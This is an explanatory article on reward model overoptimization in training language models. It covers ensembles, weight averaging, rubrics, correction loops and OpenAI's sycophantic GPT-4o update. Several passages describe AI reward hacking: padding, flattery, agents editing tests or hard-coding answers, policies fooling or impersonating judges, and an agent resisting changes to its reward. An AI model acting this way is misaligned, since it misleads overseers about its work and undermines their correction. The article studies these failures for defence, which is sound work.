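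The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot replies. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate the same responses.

For Reddit summaries, a larger reward model compared best-of-n choices with the base policy's ordinary output. It scored the best-of-n summary higher 85.3 percent of the time on average when a single reward model chose it, 87.3 percent when five models that shared their pretraining chose it, and 90 percent when the five had different pretraining. Ensembles with different pretraining also did best in reinforcement learning, with the fewest declines in quality. A second judge, a language model that had not trained on the preference comparisons,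 found more declines than the larger reward model did, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the ensemble's errors.

The ensembles didn't stop the policies from exploiting shared shortcuts. Policies trained on an ensemble overused lists about as much as policies trained on single members. Their summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. On a third task, where the reward measured only whether a summary was consistent with its source, the policy learned to write short, vague summaries with few numbers, which contained little that could be wrong.

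A penalty for disagreement can't help in such cases because the models don't disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same direction. If one model adds 0.9 to the score for every hundred extra words and the others add 1.0 and 1.1, even the lowest score rises by 0.9 per hundred words.

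Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces only the part of the error that the models do not share. Suppose half of the variance of each model's error is common to all the models and the rest is independent. Averaging five models then lowers the standard deviation of the error by 23 percent, and averaging infinitely many would lower it by 29 percent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average reward.

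Running several large reward models for every response also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version that needs less, a single reward model with three final layers that each produce a score. A policy of 1.3 billion parameters trained against it with reinforcement learning reached about the same gold score as one trained against three full models. The three scores come from the same network, so they probably share even more errors than the members of an ordinary ensemble. The gold model in this experiment came from the same family as the reward models, so it may not reveal such errors.

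### Averaging the weights

Ramé and colleagues avoid the extra compute of running several reward models by averaging the models instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained language model, with different data orders and slightly different settings, then average each parameter across them to get one model of the same size. Models fine-tuned from a common starting point stay close enough for the average to work, and often to beat the individual models, whereas averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

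The method also targets errors that arise when a reward model memorizes wrong labels. In a simplified mathematical model, Ramé and colleagues compare how much weight a feature gets if only a fraction p of the training runs learn to use it. Averaging scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². Averaging parameters instead of scores therefore lowers the weight of a feature that 90 percent of runs learn from 0.9 to 0.81, but lowers the weight of one that 20 percent learn from 0.2 to 0.04. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the training labels, the parameter-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on responses unlike the training data.

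In the main experiment, the researchers trained reward models on pairs of Reddit summaries labelled by a large language model, then used them to train policies by reinforcement learning. In comparisons by the same language model, summaries from a policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model were rated better than those from a policy trained with the best single reward model 79.4 percent of the time. Averaging the weights of two reward models also worked better than an ensemble of two. But summary quality, as measured by a separate reward model, still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse without raising peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

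A shortcut that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, so averaging does not reduce a preference for length that all the runs share. The method also requires members with the same pretraining, which rules out the kind of variety that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. The 79.4 percent is hard to interpret because the judge had also supplied the training labels. If the judge rated padded summaries higher, padding would have counted as an improvement.

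### Limiting what the score can depend on

An information bottleneck restricts how much about a response can influence its score. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced the idea to reward modelling for language models, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) develops it. The first part of the reward model turns each response into a compact code with some random noise in it, and the second part computes the score from the code alone. Training maximizes

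log-probability of the person's choice − w · information in the codes

where w is a weight that the developer chooses. The information term is the KL divergence between the distribution of codes for the given response and a fixed reference distribution.

Suppose the code is a single number and the reference is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the codes for every response follow that same curve, the information term is zero, but the score doesn't depend on the response. If the codes for one response cluster around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the term is 2.3 nats. Training therefore keeps a detail only when it improves the prediction of people's choices enough to outweigh the increase in the information term.

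*InfoRM* uses an information bottleneck to compress the reward model's input into a code. This should remove details that coincided with a few labels but have no general connection with people's choices. It is less suited to removing information about length, which helps predict those choices and takes up very little of the code. A tighter bottleneck might even discard subtle signs of accuracy before it discards length. *InfoRM* also uses the codes to detect when a policy has begun to overoptimize.

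### Training pairs that isolate a shortcut

Developers can add training comparisons in which a shortcut no longer predicts the label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that should matter for a prompt, then to rewrite responses so that each rewrite differs from the original mainly in one of those qualities. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to respond to those qualities.

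A second set of pairs trains the reward model to ignore features that don't depend on the question, such as bullet points. Each pair consists of two answers to one question, attached to an unrelated question and labeled a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so the reward model should not score one higher for having bullet points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a tie corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which the model can predict only by giving both answers the same score. If it scores a bulleted answer 1.5 points above the other, its loss is 0.95, compared with a minimum of 0.69, so training reduces the gap.

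The quality of these pairs depends on the rewriting. A language model asked to make an answer more accurate may also make it longer, and the new pair then reinforces the reward model's habit of favoring longer answers. The tie pairs are partly meant to prevent this, but they can teach the reward model to ignore length when the answers are relevant only if what it learns from irrelevant answers carries over.

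A 2023 experiment by Shen and colleagues, summarized by Lamparth and colleagues, suggests that such data can improve a policy even if they hardly affect the reward model's accuracy on a test set. The researchers fine-tuned a reward model on "contrast instructions", which pair similar instructions that call for different answers. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons changed by at most one percentage point, but human raters found the policy trained on it more useful than the policy trained on the original model (57.8 versus 50.9 percent). The result comes from a single training run.

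### Training on the exploits themselves

To make pairs like these, someone must first suspect a shortcut. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) automates the search by training a second policy to find responses that the reward model overrates. The policy earns a high reward when that reward model scores a response high and another reward model scores it low. If the policy were rewarded for disagreement alone, it could produce good responses that both models score high, but one higher than the other.

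The procedure keeps the responses found by the search on which the two models disagree by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than their average disagreement on the base policy's responses. If disagreement followed a bell curve, only about 2.5 percent of the base policy's responses would meet this threshold. The developer then adds the kept responses to the training data as examples of bad responses and retrains the reward model.

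This search relies on disagreement between reward models, so, like an ensemble, it misses errors that all the models share. In the table of three reward models, it would find the exploit that works only on model 1 but not the one that works on all three. It can also make the target model worse when the second model is wrong, because the developer then trains the target model to reject a good response. Reading a sample of the responses before retraining would catch some of these cases.

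### Editing a finished reward model

A developer who already knows which tricks work on a reward model may not need to retrain it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the reward model's last layer, the reward head. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h. The head multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the score is w · h, where w is the list of weights.

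The method needs pairs of a good response and a "hacked" version with one deliberate flaw. It keeps only the pairs where the reward model prefers the hacked version. For each type of flaw, it averages the difference in h between the two versions over these pairs to get one direction. It then multiplies the part of w that lies along these directions by a strength α and subtracts the result from w.

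Suppose h has just two numbers, which roughly track soundness and polish, and w is (1, 0.8). A good response with h = (2, 1) scores 2.8, and a hacked one with h = (1, 3) scores 3.4. Subtracting the good response's h from the hacked one's gives the direction (−1, 2). Removing the part of w along this direction leaves (1.12, 0.56), and both responses now score 2.8. Setting α = 1 always produces a tie on the average pair, so reversing the preference requires a larger α. At α = 1.25, w becomes (1.15, 0.5), and the good response wins by 2.8 to 2.65. In the paper's experiments, the best α was above 1 for all eight reward models.

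Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs to test this. For most pairs, two attorneys prepared a legal or compliance question with a good answer, and a language model rewrote the answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flaws included unsupported citations, missing reasoning steps and missing necessary caveats. One reward model preferred the good answer only 21 percent of the time when the flawed one lacked necessary caveats.

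For each reward model, the researchers chose the three or four legal categories where it did worst and edited its head, using about 20 training pairs per category. On new pairs from those categories, the models scored the good answer higher 62 percent of the time on average before the edit and 86 percent after it. Fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons, reached about 70 percent. These averages come from the paper's table, and its text gives somewhat smaller gains. In the other categories, accuracy rose for five models and fell by less than two points for three.

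Some side effects were larger. On a separate benchmark, one edited model's accuracy rose from 32 to 64 percent for chat but fell from 36 to 29 percent for mathematics. The method also requires access to the model's weights and does not apply to generative reward models. The main gap in the evidence is that Liu and colleagues tested the edited models only on fixed pairs, without using them to train a policy. They already had examples of every flaw in the test categories, but a policy in training could find others.

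### What happens when a policy trains on the corrected reward

Lamparth and colleagues studied this problem with the simplest correction for length, a penalty on every token. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The table gives the average over four seeds for each setting.

| | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
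|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Confidence stated in its answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". In their account, correcting for one shortcut doesn't remove the optimization pressure, so the policy shifts to another shortcut that still raises the score. For example, cutting words removes hedges, and reward models tend to favour unhedged answers.

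The accuracy result is better supported than the explanation for it. Stated confidence rose by only four points, and the researchers did not check whether the reward had come to depend more on confident wording. Accuracy also varied widely across the four runs with the largest penalty, with a 95 percent interval of 29 to 52 percent. Still, a developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

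A length penalty could encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the training experiment, however, the measures of flattery did not change significantly.

They also retested two published corrections for length, using best-of-n with five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On a set of general prompts, this reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure pools responses to different prompts, while best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction overshot for the four newer reward models, which now favoured shorter responses.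 For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On mathematics problems, all four favoured longer responses more than before. The quality of the chosen responses to general prompts fell for two of the five models and rose for two.

The second correction, by Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it. This moved the correlation within prompts towards zero for all five models and improved the chosen responses for four. It may have worked better because it compares responses to the same prompt, as best-of-n does.

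Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another shortcut or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the test includes the true reward of every response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and produces each of these outcomes by changing only the base policy. For instance, training can select more confident responses only if the base policy's responses vary in tone.

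A review of 30 published works on correcting reward model biases found none that reported enough evidence to show that the correction worked. Twelve showed that a policy improved but did not measure its other shortcuts. The review recommends testing a correction by running best-of-n or short reinforcement learning from at least two base policies, with and without the correction, and measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery each time. Developers should also compare the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction, because a correction that narrows the spread acts like a stronger KL penalty.

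### Matching the method to the error

A developer can find out whether accidental or shared errors matter more by training two or three reward models on the same comparisons with different seeds and using each to pick the best of n responses. If an independent judge rates some of one model's picks poorly and the other models also score them low, the errors are accidental. If all the models score them high, the errors are shared, and combining the models won't help.

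| Kind of error | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Average the weights | Several training runs, but only one model to run |
| Accidental, with large overestimates by single models | Ensemble with the minimum or a variance penalty | Several training runs and several models to run |
| Accidental, not yet found | Adversarial training | A reinforcement learning run for the search, then retraining |
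| Shared and known, with data to spare | Pairs that isolate the shortcut | Writing and checking the pairs, then retraining |
| Shared and known, with access to the weights | Edit the reward head | A few dozen pairs and almost no computation |

For accidental errors, averaging the weights is a sensible first choice because it takes little more compute than the test that revealed them. Ensembles of separately pretrained models are more robust, but few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. Both methods are safer choices than an edit because they have improved policies in reinforcement learning, while the edit has so far succeeded only on fixed pairs. Editing takes little compute, so it is worth trying on a known flaw, provided that the developer then trains a policy on the edited model and checks what else has changed.

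None of these methods deals with an error that all the reward models share and nobody has noticed. Such an error may become visible only after a policy learns to exploit it, and correcting it then requires new judgements of the policy's outputs.

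## Correcting the reward during training

As a policy trains, its outputs move away from those that people originally compared, so new judgements are most useful when they cover its current outputs. Training also spares developers much of the search for exploits, because exploits they would hardly ever see in a sample from the base policy become common.

In the three-response example, a comparison helps correct the exploit's score only if it pairs the exploit with a different kind of answer. The table gives the expected number of such pairs among 1,000 pairs drawn from each policy.

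| Policy | Share of exploits | Useful pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | 2 |
| β = 1 | 1.1% | 21 |
| β = 0.5 | 8.8% | 160 |
| β = 1/3 | 43% | 491 |
| β = 0.2 | 98% | 44 |

The number drops in the last row because most pairs then contain two exploits, and comparing them doesn't show whether either is better or worse than a good answer. A developer who collects new comparisons only after the policy has collapsed should therefore pair the policy's outputs with responses from earlier versions.

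With scores of 3 for the exploit and 1 for the good answer, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the exploit 88 percent of the time. If people judge by the true rewards of −1 and 1, they will prefer it only 12 percent of the time. Refitting the reward model to enough of these choices gives the good answer the higher score, and further training makes the exploit rare again. The policy may then find another overrated output, so the developer has to repeat the process.

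### The loop

Christiano and colleagues ran such a loop continuously while their agents learned:

1. The agent acts and trains on the predicted reward.
2. A program takes pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends some of them to a person.
3. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two are impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair.
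4. The program refits the reward model to the collected choices, and the agent continues training on the new scores.

The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, predicted a person's choice for each with three reward models, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. A pair would probably be sent if the models gave the left clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning, but not if all three gave it 90 percent. On some tasks, this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random. It also misses errors that the models share. A developer should therefore also send the highest-scoring outputs, where overestimates do the most damage, and a random sample to catch unexpected errors.

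For Atari games, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of random play before training began, so that the agent would not start by learning from an untrained reward model. They then asked for comparisons less and less often, at half the initial rate by 5 million frames and a tenth of it by 45 million. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that the newest ones were not outweighed by older ones.

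*AERO* (2026) describes a way to save labelling effort with language models. People label the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and the ensemble labels the rest. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the human labels. If they also trained on their own labels, they would gradually become more confident in their mistakes.

To find out how much the later comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on a reward learned only from comparisons made at the start. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so human error played no part. In the table-tennis game Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, perhaps because an untrained player loses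 many points and wins few, so the early clips showed the penalty for losing a point but not the reward for winning one. If comparisons had continued during training, they would have included clips of these rallies as soon as the agent began to play that way, and the reward could have been corrected without anyone having to notice the problem first.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

This loop corrects bad behaviour only after the agent has tried it, which is too late if the behaviour itself does damage. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed asking people about behaviour the agent has not tried. The agent first explores at random, and a program uses the recordings to train a model of how the environment responds to actions. The program uses this model to construct hypothetical sequences of events, and a person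 labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program then retrains the reward models and constructs new sequences until the person is satisfied with them.

The program looks for the sequence τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the sequence's probability under the model of the environment, and a larger λ makes the sequence more realistic. J takes four forms. Maximizing the disagreement among the reward models finds cases they are unsure about. Maximizing the predicted reward reveals what an agent would do if it pursued the current reward, so that a person can reject an exploit before any agent uses it. Minimizing the predicted reward supplies examples of danger, and maximizing the distance from earlier sequences adds variety.

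The researchers tested this on a navigation task with a goal in one corner of a square and a trap in the opposite corner. During training the agent started beside the goal and almost never came near the trap, but in the test it started beside the trap. When people judged only what the agent did in training, the reward model never learned that the trap was bad, and the agent ended up in it 75 percent of the time. When people judged hypothetical sequences, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered one.

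Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the change of starting point made it easy for their method to outperform the older ones. In a car-racing game with no such change, their method still did better, mostly because the older methods produced few examples of the car leaving the road. All the labels came from simulated users, who never find a strange image hard to judge. The method also needs a good model of the environment, and exploring at random to build one could be dangerous. The researchers suggest using recordings of safe experts or past failures instead.

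People can easily judge a chatbot's hypothetical behaviour by reading a response without sending it to a user, but for an agent that changes files or operates equipment, they have to predict what its actions would do.

### Repeated rounds for language models

Developers of language models often collect comparisons in rounds. They train a policy, label its outputs, fit a new reward model and train again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the policy's responses to 1,000 prompts.

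The reward models became harder to exploit. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the base policy. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Part of this improvement came from having more data, since pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best results. But later rounds also improved on the first when each reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons, so fresh outputs helped even without a larger dataset. Averaging the scores or weights of the old and new reward models was not clearly better than using the newest model alone, although with larger reward models, ensembles came close to the results from pooled data.

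The starting point for each round mattered too. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy has learned. Policies that continued from the previous round's result overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after so much optimization. Starting each round from a mixture of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs. Refitting the reward model after a collapse is therefore unlikely to repair the collapsed policy.

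Updating the reward model and the policy after every small batch avoids long waits between corrections. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy. In each batch, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and a simulated judge compared two of the responses to each prompt. The program then made a small adjustment to the reward model, followed by one to the policy. The best version also used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a policy trained in the standard way on 200,000 comparisons of the base policy's responses.

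The researchers extrapolate that the advantage would grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons. The flattening that Wolf and colleagues found does not contradict this, because the factor measures how many labels the standard method would need to do as well, and that method improves very slowly with more data. A more important limitation is that the simulated judge, a large learned reward model, both supplied the labels and rated the final policies, so the experiment would not reveal the judge's errors.

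Even with fresh labels, earlier methods that updated continuously collapsed after some number of batches. These methods reinforce a response with a signal equal to the predicted probability that it beats another, minus one half, so a response with a 70 percent chance of winning gets a signal of 0.2. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every signal. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version also avoided the worst of the collapse, but produced weaker policies.

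*Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one that is updated during training on mathematics problems. With the fixed model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on a separate test fell from 58 percent to below 52. With updates, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05 percent, so the updates prevented the large drop but did not raise accuracy much above its earlier level.

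The source of the new labels matters. Wang and colleagues warn that if an evaluator and a policy adapt to each other without outside information, both can settle on the same shortcuts. They conclude that such a loop still needs preference data from people.

### Signs that the reward is failing

The clearest warning is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent judge's ratings level off or fall. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* when they trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks without checkable answers: replying to a patient as a counsellor, with a reward learned from psychologists' preferences, and writing short stories. The reward model's scores rose throughout, but performance on outside benchmarks peaked and then declined, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling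 and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories.

Sudden changes in length or style are another sign, and they are easy to measure. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, so a person rating responses one at a time may never object. Developers have to count recurring words, openings and formats across many responses. They should also check the reasoning a model writes before its answer, since Baldo and colleagues found repeated patterns there too, even though the reward model did not score it.

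Small samples reveal such habits late. The researchers had a language model inspect 32 responses every five steps, two for each of 16 prompts, and report a habit only if it appeared in responses to at least two prompts. If a habit occurs independently in 1 percent of responses, one inspection has a 4 percent chance of meeting that condition. At 10 percent, the chance is 84 percent. Larger samples would catch rarer habits, though they could still miss a habit that appears only on one kind of prompt.

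A third warning sign is growing disagreement among separately trained reward models, as the ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues showed. Steady agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the models may share an error.

These signs are good reasons to pause the run and have people compare recent outputs with those of an earlier version, but none of them proves that the true reward is falling. The independent judge might be wrong, or a change in length might be an improvement. If people find the recent outputs worse, the developer can return to the earlier version, refit the reward model to the new comparisons and resume training.

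Refitting may still not be enough. When Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on the bad behaviours they had found, reward hacking continued. Subtracting a penalty for each known behaviour during training worked better, and the counselling policy finished at 3.80 and the story policy at 60.5. But the "Okay" openings still spread as before until they were explicitly penalized.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

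The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025, is a well-documented failure of this kind. The model became notorious for flattery, but its sycophancy also included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

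A small change in the weights of a combined reward can reverse the behavior that training favors. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 2 points higher on user ratings. If the ratings carry 30 percent of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.1 higher overall. At 35 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, and training pushes the policy toward flattery.

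Offline evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company relied on the favourable results despite the testers' unease and released the model.

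The A/B tests gave little independent evidence because they measured thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between responses, much the same information that had gone into the new reward signal. A policy that learned to please users in the moment would do well on both the tests and the reward. Of the signals in the review, only the testers' reaction came from a different kind of judgement. OpenAI's shorter statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and failed to account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

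OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI still had a version it trusted, it could act before repairing the new policy or working out exactly which reward was at fault.

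OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight. These changes help with sycophancy, and hands-on testing might also help catch failures that nobody has identified yet. But the diagnosis rests on the company's own early analysis, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model with each training change removed to see which one mattered.

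### What correction requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that an agent sacrifices attributes its reward omits, also studied what happens if people can change the reward as the agent works. At regular intervals, a person sees the state of the world and either gives the agent a new proxy reward or switches the agent off. The proxy should include the attributes where more resources would do the most good at that moment. If the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between checks, each step increases the true reward.

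In the two-attribute example with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the sensitivity of y at (4, 2) is four times that of x, so the person gives the agent a proxy that counts y. As y rises and x falls, the sensitivities converge until they are equal at the best state, (3.32, 3.32). If the agent goes slightly past this point, the person can switch to a proxy that counts x. But if the agent moves so fast that it reaches (0, 4.25) before the next check, the true reward will already have fallen from 6 to 4.25.

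With more attributes, this scheme may stop short of the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can reach the best state by always including the most and least sensitive attributes in the reward, if the agent keeps all the others constant. The agent then shifts resources from where they matter least to where they matter most.

Neth objects that people lack the measurements both schemes need, which cover the sensitivities and every attribute, since any attribute might have to enter the proxy at some stage. He still accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent its failure.

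In his more modest alternative, which he calls "chill optimization", people only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse. They stop the agent when things get worse, build a better proxy if they can, and start again. This limits the loss but cannot guarantee any improvement, because the true reward might fall from the start. OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Even the direction of change can be hard to judge, though, since A/B tests of that update had indicated an improvement.

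Stopping in time also depends on the harm being gradual or reversible. An agent that can predict the results of its actions might find a plan that the reward model rates very highly without ever having tried anything like it. People would have had no similar behaviour to label, so if carrying out the plan once did irreversible damage, correcting the reward model afterwards would be too late. Even perfectly accurate human judgements would not help, because people would judge the plan only after the agent had carried it out. Such an agent might also foresee that people will change its reward, and prevent them from doing so because the change would lead to a lower score under the current reward.

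The argument applies to an agent that plans to raise its predicted reward, and whether ordinary training produces such an agent is disputed. A developer could make one safer by adding a detector that blocks any plan whose results look unlike anything in the training data. The detector would have to withstand the same search for exploits as the reward model, although recognising that an outcome is unfamiliar is easier than judging how good it is. It would also block good plans that happen to be new. Having people review plans before the agent acts, as Reddy and colleagues propose, could stop a harmful plan before it is carried out, but only if the agent's predictions are accurate and people can recognise that the plan is harmful.

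## Replacing part of the learned reward with checks and written criteria

People correct a reward model during training by giving it more judgements of outputs, the same kind of data it learned from at the start. For some parts of the objective, a developer can do without those judgements. A program can test whether code works, and experts can write down what a good answer must contain. Both substitutes change only the step of the training loop in which the reward model scores a response.

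The part of the reward that an automatic check covers needs no comparisons and no reward model. In mathematics, a program compares the response's final answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs unit tests, which are short programs that call the code with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected output. A rubric is a list of written criteria, each with a weight. A language model still does the scoring, but it decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met.

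### What a check removes and what it leaves

A check has no learned errors. Its result doesn't depend on tone or length, and it is as accurate on the policy's last outputs as on its first. A pass/fail reward also has a maximum score, so an exploit can score as high as a genuine solution but no higher. In the example with three responses, the exploit took over because it scored 3 and the good answer scored 1. If both had scored 1, the exponential formula would have multiplied both probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio would have stayed at one exploit for every 500 good answers at any penalty strength.

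This protection disappears on hard tasks, where honest solutions are rare. Suppose the base policy solves a problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and passes the tests by cheating once in 100. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy passes the tests 99.6 percent of the time, but 91 percent of its responses are cheats. A small length penalty can make this worse, because cheats are often shorter than honest solutions.

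A check also covers only part of the objective. Unit tests don't measure whether code is readable or secure, and they try only some of the possible inputs. If a program is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, 20 randomly chosen tests will all miss the fault 82 percent of the time. A check may also reject correct answers, for example by marking "1/2" wrong because the answer key has "0.5". NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

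### A small rubric

Suppose a user writes that her father takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has started taking ibuprofen for his knee, and she asks whether this is safe. It isn't, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. A short answer tells her that he should stop the ibuprofen and call his pharmacist today because of the bleeding risk. A longer one explains the risk, describes the warning signs and recommends paracetamol for the future, but says he can keep taking ibuprofen until he sees his doctor next month.

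| Item | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says to consult a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names a warning sign of bleeding | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests another painkiller | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The long answer gets full marks and could put the father in hospital. But a pharmacist who read this rubric would soon notice that no item covers whether the father should stop taking the ibuprofen. In a reward model, the same omission would be hidden among billions of parameters. Adding the item with a weight of 5 gives the short answer 12 points out of 15 and the long one 10. With a weight below 3, the long answer would still score higher, so the developer has to get the weights roughly right as well as the list of items.

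A rubric's reliability also depends on the model that applies it. Suppose that model wrongly passes a confident bluff on one item 10 percent of the time. If the policy can't answer the question and bluffs in 16 different ways, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one bluff passes (assuming independent errors), and training will reinforce the wording that passed. A program can instead check items that need no judgement, such as a word limit or a required date.

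### Whether rubrics delay overoptimization

There is reason to expect a rubric to delay degenerate solutions somewhat, because it caps the reward. A reward model that has learned to add 0.2 points for every 50 words keeps rewarding padding, while a rubric gives no credit for extra words once the response meets every item. The policy can still reach full marks by fooling the judge.

Baldo and colleagues added penalties for known bad habits to a learned reward, which amounts to using a rubric with negative weights. The resulting counselling and story policies were better than those from uncorrected training, which gives some support for rubrics. But the list of habits grew during training, so this is evidence for a rubric that someone keeps extending, and we can infer little from it about a fixed one.

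Evidence about model judges in general is less encouraging. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways policies have learned to get past a language model that judges them in training. Some policies made their hacks too subtle for the judge to notice, and some tricked the judge by impersonating it. A rubric narrows the question the judge has to answer, which should make some bluffs harder, but a rubric by itself doesn't prevent either trick.

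### How agents get past tests

An agent that works on a computer can often access the tests or the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave an early description of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR had tried out its software and research tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks robust to cheating, but newer models still raised their scores by modifying the tests or scoring code, or by obtaining an existing solution.

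Agents can also hard-code the answers. If the tests check the largest prime factor of 15, 28 and 97, a program that stores 5, 7 and 97 will pass without factoring anything. One hidden test with another number would expose it. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks where such cheating was easy and compared several ways of detecting it. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

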